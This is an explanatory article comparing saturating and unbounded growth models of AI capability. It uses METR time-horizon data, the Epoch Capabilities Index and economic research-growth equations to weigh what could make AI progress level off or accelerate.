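# Saturating and unbounded growth models of AI capability, and how to weight them

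## What are saturating and unbounded growth models?

Growth models of AI capability are curves that forecasters fit to past measurements of what AI systems can do and then extend into the future. In a saturating model, capability approaches a finite ceiling, K. The standard example is the logistic curve, or S-curve. An unbounded model has no ceiling. Capability may grow by a fixed amount each year, by a fixed percentage, or superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

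Forecasters mostly use these curves to estimate when AI will reach a capability threshold, L, such as the ability to finish month-long software projects. Nobody knows which curve is right, so a forecaster may assign each of several curves a probability, called its weight, and combine the results.

### One series and three continuations

The best-known series of measurements comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates a system's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in February 2025, GPT-5 reached 214 minutes that August, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November.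 For Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, METR (2026) estimated about 12 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent systems such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a work week, and that the horizon at the frontier doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

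Suppose the horizon stood at 40 hours on 20 November 2026, and the threshold is one working month, or 167 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach the threshold after about 2.06 doublings, or 7.4 months. Growth could also speed up, or continue at the same pace at first and then level off. The table shows all three cases for this threshold and for a threshold of one working year.

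| Continuation from 40 hours | Month-long tasks (167 hours) | Year-long tasks (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up: first doubling takes 3.6 months, each later one 15% less than the last | mid-June 2027 | start of February 2028 |
| Stays exponential: doubles every 3.6 months | early July 2027 | end of July 2028 |
| Levels off: logistic with a ceiling of 200 hours | early December 2027 | never |

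The 15% and the 200 hours are made-up inputs. With a ceiling of 150 hours, month-long tasks would never arrive either.

The choice between steady and accelerating growth moves the date for the nearer threshold by less than three weeks. Measurement error matters more, because METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of the metric, put the error on a single horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, which is one doubling, or 3.6 months. For year-long tasks, the choice between steady and accelerating growth moves the date by half a year. If capability levels off below a threshold, it never reaches that threshold.

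Forecasts also depend on the assumed pace of growth, even when the curve's shape stays the same. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's metric and chose the 167-hour threshold. Using an exponential, they estimated that AI would reach the threshold around mid-2029 if the trend since 2019 continued, and in 2027 or even late 2026 if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued.

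### The formulas

Let h(t) be the horizon at time t and h₀ its starting value. We can compare curves by their growth rate, which is the increase per unit of time divided by the current level. The doubling time of an exponential is ln 2 divided by its growth rate, so doubling every 3.6 months means a growth rate of about 0.19 per month.

| Curve | h(t) | Growth rate | Doublings | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
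| Linear | h₀ + bt | b/h | each takes twice as long as the last | none |
| Exponential | h₀e^(rt) | r | all take equally long | none |
| Logistic | K/(1 + (K/h₀ − 1)e^(−rt)) | r(1 − h/K) | nearly equal at first, then longer, then none | K |
| Gompertz | K·exp(−b·e^(−ct)) | c·ln(K/h) | longer from the outset, then none | K |
| Hyperbolic | A/(t₀ − t) | 1/(t₀ − t) | each takes half as long as the last | none |

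Unbounded growth need not be fast, as the linear row shows. A horizon that gains ten hours every year eventually passes any threshold, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

To derive the logistic's growth rate, let u = (K/h₀ − 1)e^(−rt), so that h = K/(1 + u). Differentiating gives dh/dt = rKu/(1 + u)², and dividing by h gives the growth rate, ru/(1 + u). Since 1/(1 + u) is h/K, this equals r(1 − h/K). The curve therefore grows at nearly the full rate r while h is far below the ceiling K, at 90% of r when h is a tenth of K, and at half of r when h is half of K. The amount gained per unit of time, rh(1 − h/K), is greatest at h = K/2, the inflection point, where the curve stops steepening.

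Now multiply the top and bottom of the logistic formula by h₀e^(rt)/K. It becomes

h(t) = h₀e^(rt) / (1 + (h₀/K)(e^(rt) − 1)).

In the logistic formula, the numerator is the exponential, and the denominator slows growth. The ceiling, K, appears only in the denominator. As K goes to infinity, the denominator goes to 1, leaving the exponential, so the exponential is the logistic with 1/K = 0. A forecaster who picks the exponential over the logistic is therefore making a claim about the size of K, but estimates of K from the early part of the curve are very unstable.

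The Gompertz curve is also an S-curve, but an asymmetric one. Its inflection point is at K/e, about 37% of the ceiling K, and it then approaches the ceiling slowly. Its relative growth rate falls by the same amount with every doubling from the start, whereas a logistic curve looks exponential until it is fairly close to the ceiling. Two forecasters who agree on the ceiling can therefore disagree about when the slowdown should become visible.

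The hyperbolic curve is the standard superexponential one, and it reaches infinity at the finite date t₀. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, which is a sharp acceleration. Raising the denominator to a power p greater than 1 makes the acceleration more gradual, so that each doubling takes 2^(−1/p) times as long as the last. The 15% speed-up in the example corresponds to a p of about 4.3.

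### How METR builds the time horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. The tasks take a human from about a second to 30 hours; one three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. Researchers timed skilled professionals attempting most of the tasks and estimated times for the rest. AI systems then attempted each task about eight times.

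For each AI system, a logistic regression relates success to the logarithm of task length:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the human time for the task, and the regression estimates h and β separately for each system. Equivalently, the odds of success equal (h/t)^β. When t equals h the odds are even, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β controls how quickly the success rate falls on longer tasks. At the 80% horizon the odds are four to one, so that horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.8 to 1.

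This S-curve describes how one system's success rate varies with task length, and it has limits at 0 and 1 because every probability does. It is easy to confuse with logistic growth, but it gives no evidence about whether horizons will level off over the years.

Time enters only at the next step, where Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each horizon against the system's release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on this plot means that the horizon grows exponentially, and its slope gave a doubling time of 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). Choosing a straight line therefore assumes exponential growth, and anyone can fit a different curve to the same horizons. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve instead.

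The estimated doubling time depends on the starting date of the trend line. With the enlarged suite of 228 tasks, METR got 196 days for the period since 2019 (using older estimates for the earliest systems), 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The doubling time is much less sensitive to errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those estimates through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

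Horizons also depend on the kind of task. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, so anyone claiming that horizons have levelled off would need to specify the domain.

### How Epoch AI builds the ECI

The other measure that matters here is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research group Epoch AI. It starts from ordinary benchmark scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method and applied it to 1,324 scores of 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks. They modelled the score of system m on benchmark b as

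score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the system's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how widely the benchmark's questions spread in difficulty. A system whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Systems that have taken some of the same tests tie the benchmarks together, so an old system and a new one get places on one scale even if they share no test.

That scale has no upper limit and no natural zero or unit. For example, adding the same number to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes the published index by convention, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) gives the anchors as 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. Differences between systems are meaningful on such an index, but ratios are not, so it makes no sense to say that "the ECI doubled". A high ECI also doesn't establish what a system can do at work. Hong (2026), in *How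 good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six systems on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the group's standard for an employee.

### Three things that "saturation" can mean

People who say that AI is "saturating" may be making any of three separate claims: that a benchmark has run out of hard questions, that progress has slowed, or that capability has reached a ceiling.

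Benchmarks often saturate within months or years of their release, as Ho and colleagues note. Once two systems both score close to 100%, the test cannot distinguish them, however much their abilities differ. METR's own suite ran into this problem. In March 2026 it had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and by May METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. With so few long tasks, the estimates became sensitive to results on short ones. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, a strictly better record than its real one, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve could now drop more steeply. The remedy is to add longer tasks. METR's November 2026 update did so, and the exponential trend continued, according to Newsroom America's *METR's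 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Progress slows when the growth rate falls. If the doubling time rose from four months to twelve, the slowdown would be sharp and every forecast milestone would come later, but the horizon would still eventually pass 167 hours, 2,000 hours, and any other length.

Only a ceiling makes a threshold permanently unreachable, and only if the threshold lies above it. A ceiling of 10,000 hours would have cut the growth rate by less than 2% at the 167-hour mark, so it would barely affect a forecast of month-long tasks. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the ceiling K lies below the threshold L, or close enough above it to matter, because "will capability saturate?" is too vague to put a probability on.

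### A ceiling in hours and a ceiling in the logarithm

If the horizon in hours has a ceiling, so does its logarithm. But fitting a logistic curve to the hours gives a very different forecast from fitting one to their logarithm, even when both forecasts level off at the same horizon.

If a time horizon climbs from 1 minute towards a ceiling of 10,000 minutes (about a working month), a logistic in minutes has its inflection point at 5,000 minutes, one doubling short of the ceiling. On the usual logarithmic plot, this curve looks almost straight for most of the way and then bends abruptly. A logistic in the logarithm of minutes has its inflection point at 100 minutes, halfway up the logarithmic scale. After that, each doubling takes longer than the last, though a plot in plain hours would keep steepening until about 68 hours. Someone who fits the S-curve to the logarithm therefore assumes an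 early and very gradual slowdown, perhaps unintentionally.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves without ceilings on four measures of capability. It first took the logarithm of METR's time horizons, so for that measure its "linear" curve is exponential growth in hours, and its "exponential" curve is double exponential growth.

The ECI behaves like a logarithm of the horizon. Ho and colleagues found that the formula horizon ≈ exp(3.69C − 4.58) related their capability score, C, to METR's horizons fairly well (R² of 0.85). Frontier capability was rising linearly by about 0.55 units a year, which under this formula multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year. If capability topped out half a unit higher, which is less than a year's progress at that pace, the ceiling on the horizon would be about six times higher.

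Neither scale is obviously the natural one. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how hard tasks are for AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of any bend in the horizon trend could therefore come from the scale used to measure it. Kwa and colleagues mention a more extreme possibility, that an artificial general intelligence could technically have an infinite horizon. If a system succeeded more than half the time at tasks of every length, the fitted curve would never cross 50%, even though the system's ability could be finite.

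### Weight on a model and weight on a trajectory

The weight a forecaster puts on a growth model is the probability they give to capability following it. The prior weight is that probability before the data in question come in. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to the accelerating curve in the first table, 50% to the exponential and 30% to the logistic with its ceiling of 200 hours. The chance of month-long tasks by the end of July 2027 is then 70%, because only the first two curves have crossed that threshold by then. The chance of year-long tasks by the end of 2028 is also 70%, and it stays at 70% after that because the logistic never reaches them. A forecaster can't average the dates when one of them is "never", so they have to combine probabilities instead.

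Real forecasts are more complicated because each model has unknown parameters. A logistic with an uncertain K gives a range of forecasts, only some of which pass the threshold.

Many forecasters handle this by simulating thousands of possible paths, each with its own growth rate and perhaps its own ceiling. They give each path a trajectory weight, usually based on how well it matches the observed data. If 400 of 1,000 paths cross the threshold by some date, equal weights give a probability of 40%. If those 400 match the latest measurements better and each gets double weight, the probability rises to 800 out of 1,400, or 57%.

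When the simulation draws paths in proportion to the prior weights, the trajectory weights for each growth model add up to that model's updated weight. Trajectory weights also distinguish between paths within the same model. For example, a reliable measurement of 180 hours would rule out every logistic path with a ceiling of 150 hours but barely affect those with a ceiling of 5,000 hours.

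## What could make AI capability level off?

A logistic curve has a ceiling, but its formula doesn't explain what would cause one. Progress could slow because computing power grows more slowly, training data runs short, ideas become harder to find, or one-off gains run out. Some tasks also have results that are hard to check, computation has physical limits, and companies or governments may hold AI back on purpose. Most of these causes would lengthen the doubling time without stopping growth, so they fit a slowing curve with no ceiling better than a logistic curve.

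### Slower growth of compute

AI developers have for years expanded their compute, the amount of calculation at their disposal, at a roughly constant exponential rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived what would happen to time horizons if that expansion slowed. Let h be the 50% horizon, C the training compute, E the compute that researchers spend on experiments, and A the efficiency of the algorithms, so that AC is effective compute. The derivation rests on two equations:

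horizon: h = F(AC)

research: dA/dt ∝ A^(1−μ)E^λ, with μ and λ positive.

The research equation comes from the economics of innovation. A larger λ means extra experiments help more, and a larger μ means each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

Write g for a growth rate. Dividing the research equation by A gives g_A ∝ E^λ/A^μ. If E grows steadily, g_A settles at the value that keeps this fraction constant, which requires μg_A = λg_E. Algorithms therefore improve at the rate g_A = (λ/μ)g_E. Now suppose a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ%. Then g_h = γ(g_C + g_A), and if training and experimental compute both grow at the rate g,

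g_h = γ(1 + λ/μ)g.

The horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so under these equations γ must have been constant, which makes F a power law. If F stays a power law, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant in two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share their algorithms and differ mainly in compute. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose along a nearly straight line across about four orders of magnitude of compute, and one shared slope explained 91% of the variation. The line flattened somewhat at the top, partly because of how Meta trained the larger Llama models. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%. These results are modest support for a constant γ, since they come from two families and the team inferred many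 of the horizons from other benchmarks.

The team then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. On those projections, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implied. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after compute growth slows.

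These dates already look too late. If the time horizon had kept doubling every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025, it would have grown from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025 to about 16 hours by November 2026. Faisal instead reports a horizon of about a work week. The rule could still describe the underlying trend if something is temporarily speeding up progress.

In the historical data, compute and horizons both grew roughly 3.3-fold a year, so the horizon doubled about once for each doubling of compute. The table assumes that this relation returns, and starts from a horizon of 40 hours on 20 November 2026.

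| Growth of compute per year | Doubling time of the horizon | Month-long tasks (167 hours) | Year-long tasks (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 7 months | early February 2028 | early March 2030 |
| 2.5-fold | 9 months | mid-June 2028 | end of February 2031 |
| 1.5-fold | 20.5 months | end of May 2030 | mid-July 2036 |

The middle row matches recent growth in chip sales. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, a data analysis by Josh You (Epoch AI, October 2026), estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The total computing power of installed chips has grown faster, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson). If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in that total will eventually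 slow to the same rate. The bottom row is roughly the growth that remains if spending stops growing and only the hardware improves. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that compute per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year over the long run.

The leading labs are still growing faster than the chip market. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But if a lab's compute grows fourfold a year while chip sales grow 2.5-fold, its share of the chips has to rise by 60% a year. A lab that started with 10% of the chips would need all of them within five years.

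Money runs out even sooner. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. If that grew fourfold each year for three more years, it would reach about $2.6 trillion a year. Customers also compete with researchers for chips. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found demand for AI output growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Newer chips relieve some of this pressure. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

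A sharp slowdown around the end of the decade is therefore plausible, but it wouldn't create a ceiling. Under the research equation, A^μ would still rise linearly even if compute stopped growing. Algorithms and horizons would then grow as powers of time, with each doubling taking longer than the last by a constant factor.

The slowdown could also be milder than the table implies. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that experiments limit algorithmic progress and that researchers, human or artificial, do not. If a growing supply of AI researchers can make up for scarce experiments, algorithms will keep improving when compute growth slows.

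### A shortage of data

Training also needs data. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years, and the 12-member panel that reported in November 2026 concluded that scaling has begun to run into limits. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the panel named both data and compute as constraints. According to Constantin's account of the report, *Stanford AI100 report* (2026), new, high-quality data is running short and compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel also wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way", and spending can't keep multiplying unless investors expect a return.

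*AI Summer, Data Winter* notes that, according to some projections, high-quality human text will run out between 2026 and 2032. The Chinchilla formula predicts a language model's error from its size and the amount of text it is trained on. If the amount of text stops growing, the predicted error approaches a floor no matter how large the model becomes. This floor limits only what developers can gain by training larger models to predict the same text.

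Developers have other ways to use compute. The panel itself thinks the frontier is moving towards reasoning, in which a model does more computation before it answers, and expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to matter more. Genewein and colleagues add that systems may be able to generate their own training data by acting in simulations and in the real world.

Recent results support this reply. The day after the AI100 report came out, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on the ECI, above the trend among earlier reasoning models. The ECI has no upper limit, so this is better evidence than the popular example of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where scores rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* cites that rise alongside the claim that capability is "accelerating,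 not plateauing". The AI100 panel's last takeaway is that the next five years should bring as many surprises as the past five if the pace holds. Its warning about scaling concerns the cost of one way of making progress and doesn't imply an upper limit on capability.

### Diminishing returns and harder ideas

Inputs could keep growing while each addition raises capability less. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly growth of 1.5-fold in hardware performance, 2.5-fold in investment and threefold in algorithmic efficiency, then round the product, 11.25, down to ten. At that rate, capability will rise linearly if each equal step takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, and exponentially if it rises in proportion to effective compute. Genewein and colleagues consider both possible, along with anything in between.

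Linear growth on the ECI has coincided with exponential growth in METR's time horizons, so it need not mean a serious slowdown. Logarithmic returns also have no ceiling, and they give steady gains on an index like the ECI as long as effective compute keeps multiplying at the same rate.

If investment levels off but algorithms still become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year instead of 11.25-fold, and each step in capability takes about 60% longer. But under Whitfill and colleagues' equations, algorithmic progress slows along with compute, and each step takes more than three times as long as before. Forecasters who agree about spending can therefore disagree widely about the slowdown, depending on whether they think algorithmic progress comes mainly from experiments or from researchers.

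Research may also become less productive. The philosopher Thorstad (2022) argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that predictions of runaway self-improvement rest on implausible assumptions about growth. One of his examples, described in *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis*, is Moore's law, the rough doubling of hardware capacity every two years. By one leading estimate, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law still held over that period because the industry added more people and money. Falling research productivity need not slow progress as long as research effort grows fast enough to compensate.

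The futurist Ramez Naam builds on this in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), where he argues against an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI would build a better successor faster than the last. AI already outperforms people at some narrow tasks, he writes, but real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, and impressive headline gains bring sharply diminishing returns. Keeping up the pace has taken exponentially more resources, and because further progress gets harder, developers may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Naam sees no runaway acceleration in the data and estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

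The research equation shows what "sustain itself" means. Suppose AI systems do all the research and their output rises in proportion to A. Replacing E with A makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−μ), so progress speeds up as the algorithms improve if λ is greater than μ and slows down if λ is smaller. The central question in Eth and Davidson (2025), *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, is whether the returns to software research, here the ratio λ/μ, are above or below one. In these terms, Naam's estimate would put the loop at 10% to 20% of the strength it needs to sustain itself.

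Even so, Naam's argument doesn't imply a ceiling. With λ below μ, A grows as a power of time and eventually passes any level, even without growth in chips or human researchers. He expects "incredibly rapid AI progress" by the standards of nearly any other technology. His argument is a reason to put less weight on hyperbolic growth, but it is little evidence for or against the logistic.

The best reply to Naam is evidence that came out after he wrote. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and it attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance (recounted in Salvaggio 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). METR stressed its substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic, which commissioned the assessment, redacted the most useful evidence. If the estimate is right, Naam's claim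 that nothing is accelerating no longer holds for Anthropic. He could still be right that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, because such a loop can speed up progress while outside inputs keep growing.

### Gains that happen only once

Horizons have grown faster since 2024 than the proportional rule predicts from compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, attributes much of the extra speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earned a high score. Labs at first used little compute for it, so they could expand it much faster than their total training compute. They can't do this indefinitely. If a lab starts with 1% of its training compute in reinforcement learning, that share can grow at most a hundredfold, and after that reinforcement learning can expand only as fast as the total.

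Two years of doubling every 3.5 months multiplies the horizon by about 116, compared with about 11 at the old seven-month pace. The spurt therefore leaves horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been, equivalent to two extra years of ordinary progress. Growth then returns to its old rate from a higher level. On a chart, this slowdown would look much like the bend of an S-curve, and a forecaster who fitted a logistic curve to it would infer a ceiling that doesn't exist.

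The post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but it hadn't shown up by METR's November 2026 update. If it came now and growth fell back to the seven-month pace, month-long tasks would arrive in February 2028 instead of July 2027.

Longer reasoning may also be a one-off gain. A developer can let a system compute a hundred times longer on each task, but eventually the answer costs more than it is worth. But a long exponential trend can consist of many one-off gains in succession. Genewein and colleagues describe algorithmic progress this way, as an accumulation of incremental changes with few breakthroughs. To predict a slowdown, a forecaster therefore needs reason to think both that the gains from reinforcement learning will end and that nothing will replace them.

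### Results that are hard to check

Reinforcement learning also needs outcomes that can be scored. Software suits it well because tests can check code within seconds. A company's strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and even then nobody can be sure why.

*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* makes a strong version of this argument. Its author doubts that a data centre full of brilliant AI systems, largely cut off from the rest of the economy, would work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease or run a Fortune 500 company. Even if AI research were completely automated, those systems would still lack what they need to become good at such problems.

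The evidence so far fits a gap between fields. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that benchmark scores rose in 2025 across language, reasoning, coding and mathematics. Coding and mathematics questions often have answers that a computer can verify. In Hong's trial on Epoch AI's own work, by contrast, no system met the standard for an employee.

Poor feedback also affects use, because someone who can't check an answer needs a system that is almost always right. On METR's fitted curve, a system with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 99% horizon of only 8 to 24 minutes, if the curve holds that far out. But if the curve's slope stays the same, the 99% horizon doubles as often as the 50% horizon. At a doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach 40 hours two to two and a half years after the 50% horizon did.

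The difficulty of checking AI's work therefore delays its use, but could have a more lasting effect on learning. If useful feedback comes only from clinical trials or business results, extra compute can't speed up learning beyond the pace of those trials and results. Capability in such fields would advance slowly while software advanced quickly, and systems that never received the feedback could level off. The remedy is to use AI in those fields and learn from the results, as people do.

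### Physical limits

Physics limits how efficient computation can become, but today's chips are far from that limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A modern AI chip uses around 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation, about 170 million times as much. Each operation erases many bits, but even allowing a generous thousand leaves room for a 170,000-fold improvement in efficiency.

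If efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues give for compute per dollar, chips would take about 30 years to reach that limit. Conventional transistors will probably stop improving well before then, so hardware progress could slow much sooner. Still, if horizons kept growing in proportion to compute, a 170,000-fold increase would lengthen a 40-hour horizon to about 3,400 working years, with no extra electricity or better algorithms. The proportional rule is not reliable over so large a range, but the calculation shows that physics gives no reason to put the ceiling K near a month or a year.

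### Deliberate restraint

Companies and governments can make AI capability level off even without a technical obstacle. They might withhold finished models, limit the training of new ones, or restrict the chips and data centres that training requires.

Withholding models affects what outsiders can measure. METR plots horizons against release dates, so if every lab held its models back for a constant six months, the line would move six months to the right and its slope would stay the same. The slope would fall if the wait kept growing. If the wait grew by three months every year, twelve months of releases would contain nine months of internal progress, and a true doubling time of 3.6 months would look like 4.8 months. If labs stopped releasing models, the public series would go flat while capability inside the companies continued to grow.

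Limits on training stop the growth itself if they cover every developer near the frontier. The frontier is the best system from any developer, so one cautious company delays it at most until a rival catches up. Limits on data centres act by restricting compute, and they already have political support. Constantin reports that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in early November 2026. Developers can build elsewhere, so compute will likely keep growing, but more slowly and at greater expense.

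Unlike a ceiling, a pause may also be followed by a jump in capability back towards the old trend once the restriction ends, because chips and research ideas can accumulate while training is halted. A logistic curve fitted to the flat stretch would not predict that jump.

### Which mechanisms put the ceiling below human experts?

Physical limits don't force AI capability to level off below the level of human experts. The human brain does expert work on about 20 watts, far less than a single AI chip uses.

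Slower compute growth, harder ideas and exhausted one-off gains don't put a ceiling there either, but they can keep AI below a given level for a long time. In the slowest row of the compute table, AI can't do year-long tasks until 2036. For a forecast that ends in 2035, that delay has the same effect as a ceiling. A forecaster may therefore think AI is unlikely to reach the threshold L by some date, yet give almost no probability to a ceiling below L.

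In principle, a shortage of human text could keep a system near the human level if it only imitates people. But developers have already moved past pure imitation. Even Naam accepts that AI is superhuman at some narrow tasks, so the ceiling for those tasks can't be below expert level.

AI capability could more plausibly level off in jobs that people learn over months of practice. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, yet Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, accepts that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this hurts their productivity. If present methods can't supply those abilities, AI could level off below experts in such jobs even while its scores on checkable tasks keep rising. Genewein and colleagues allow for this possibility, writing that the current paradigm may reach its "natural" limits by the end of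 the decade. But learning on the job must be possible, since people do it, so the limit would come from current methods and last only until someone found better ones.

Governments or companies could deliberately hold AI capability at any level, including one below human experts, for as long as they kept the restriction in place. A forecaster who puts substantial weight on a permanently low ceiling is therefore betting either that such a restriction will last or that researchers will never work out how to build machines that learn as people do.

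## What could keep capability growing, or speed it up?

Most of the slowdowns in the last section begin when one input or method runs out. Capability can keep growing if another method takes over soon enough, and it can speed up if AI systems do the research that improves their successors. Some forecasters also argue that the time horizon metric must eventually grow superexponentially, because an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

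### One S-curve after another

A series of technologies can keep improving even though each one follows an S-curve, as long as each replacement arrives before its predecessor stops improving.

Suppose every new AI method eventually multiplies the time horizon by ten, and its contribution to the logarithm of the horizon follows a logistic curve. A new method arrives each year and takes a year to climb from 10% to 90% of its full effect. These contributions add up, so the horizon grows tenfold a year on average, or doubles every 3.6 months. The growth rate stays within about 20% of that average, a variation far too small to show up in METR's noisy measurements. If methods arrived every two years instead, the horizon would double every 7.2 months on average. The inputs are made up, but the two doubling times are close to the recent pace and the pace from 2019 to 2025, respectively. A forecaster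 could therefore explain the whole speed-up by assuming that methods now arrive twice as often.

If the current method were half used up at a horizon of 40 hours and nothing replaced it, the horizon would level off at about 130 hours, short of month-long tasks.

So far, new methods have replaced older ones as sources of progress. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa of METR lists four things that labs have scaled up: pretraining, reinforcement learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning for agents, and inference, the computation a model does while it answers. He thinks one or two more could keep progress going. A new method can also speed progress up. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four capability measures, apparently because of reasoning models.

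But the next method may not arrive on time. If methods arrive at random, once a year on average, each wait has a 14% chance of lasting more than two years, and there is a 52% chance that at least one of five successive waits will last that long. The gains can also shrink. If the next method brings a tenfold gain and each later one adds 20% fewer orders of magnitude than the one before it, even an endless series adds only five orders of magnitude in total. Starting from 40 hours, the ceiling is then 4 million hours, or 2,000 working years.

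Labs have more reason to look for a new method when the old one stops producing gains, so new methods don't arrive purely by luck. Kwa's idea of progress "hitting a wall" requires several failures at once: growth in compute and research staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and labs run out of new things worth spending on. But even a strong incentive to search doesn't let us predict when a new method will arrive. The argument from successive S-curves is decent evidence against a plateau that lasts for decades, but much weaker evidence that progress will keep its pace over any particular two years.

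### When AI does the research

The research equation in the last section had experimental compute as its only input. Let R stand for all research effort, whether it comes from people, AI systems or experiments. Then

dA/dt = cR^λA^(1−μ),

where A is again the efficiency of the algorithms, λ the returns to effort, μ the difficulty of finding new ideas, and c a constant. Economists call this a semi-endogenous growth model. Research drives growth, but if μ is positive, steady growth requires ever more research effort, which normally comes from outside the model through a growing workforce. Labs can make some gains only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data.

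AI could supply the extra effort from inside. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to A, because algorithms that are twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−μ), as in the last section, so each doubling of A multiplies it by 2^(λ−μ). The table shows what this means for three values of the ratio r = λ/μ:

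| λ | μ | r | Each doubling of A takes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% less time than the last | growth accelerates |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | the same time as the last | growth stays exponential |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 7% more time than the last | growth fizzles, but never stops |

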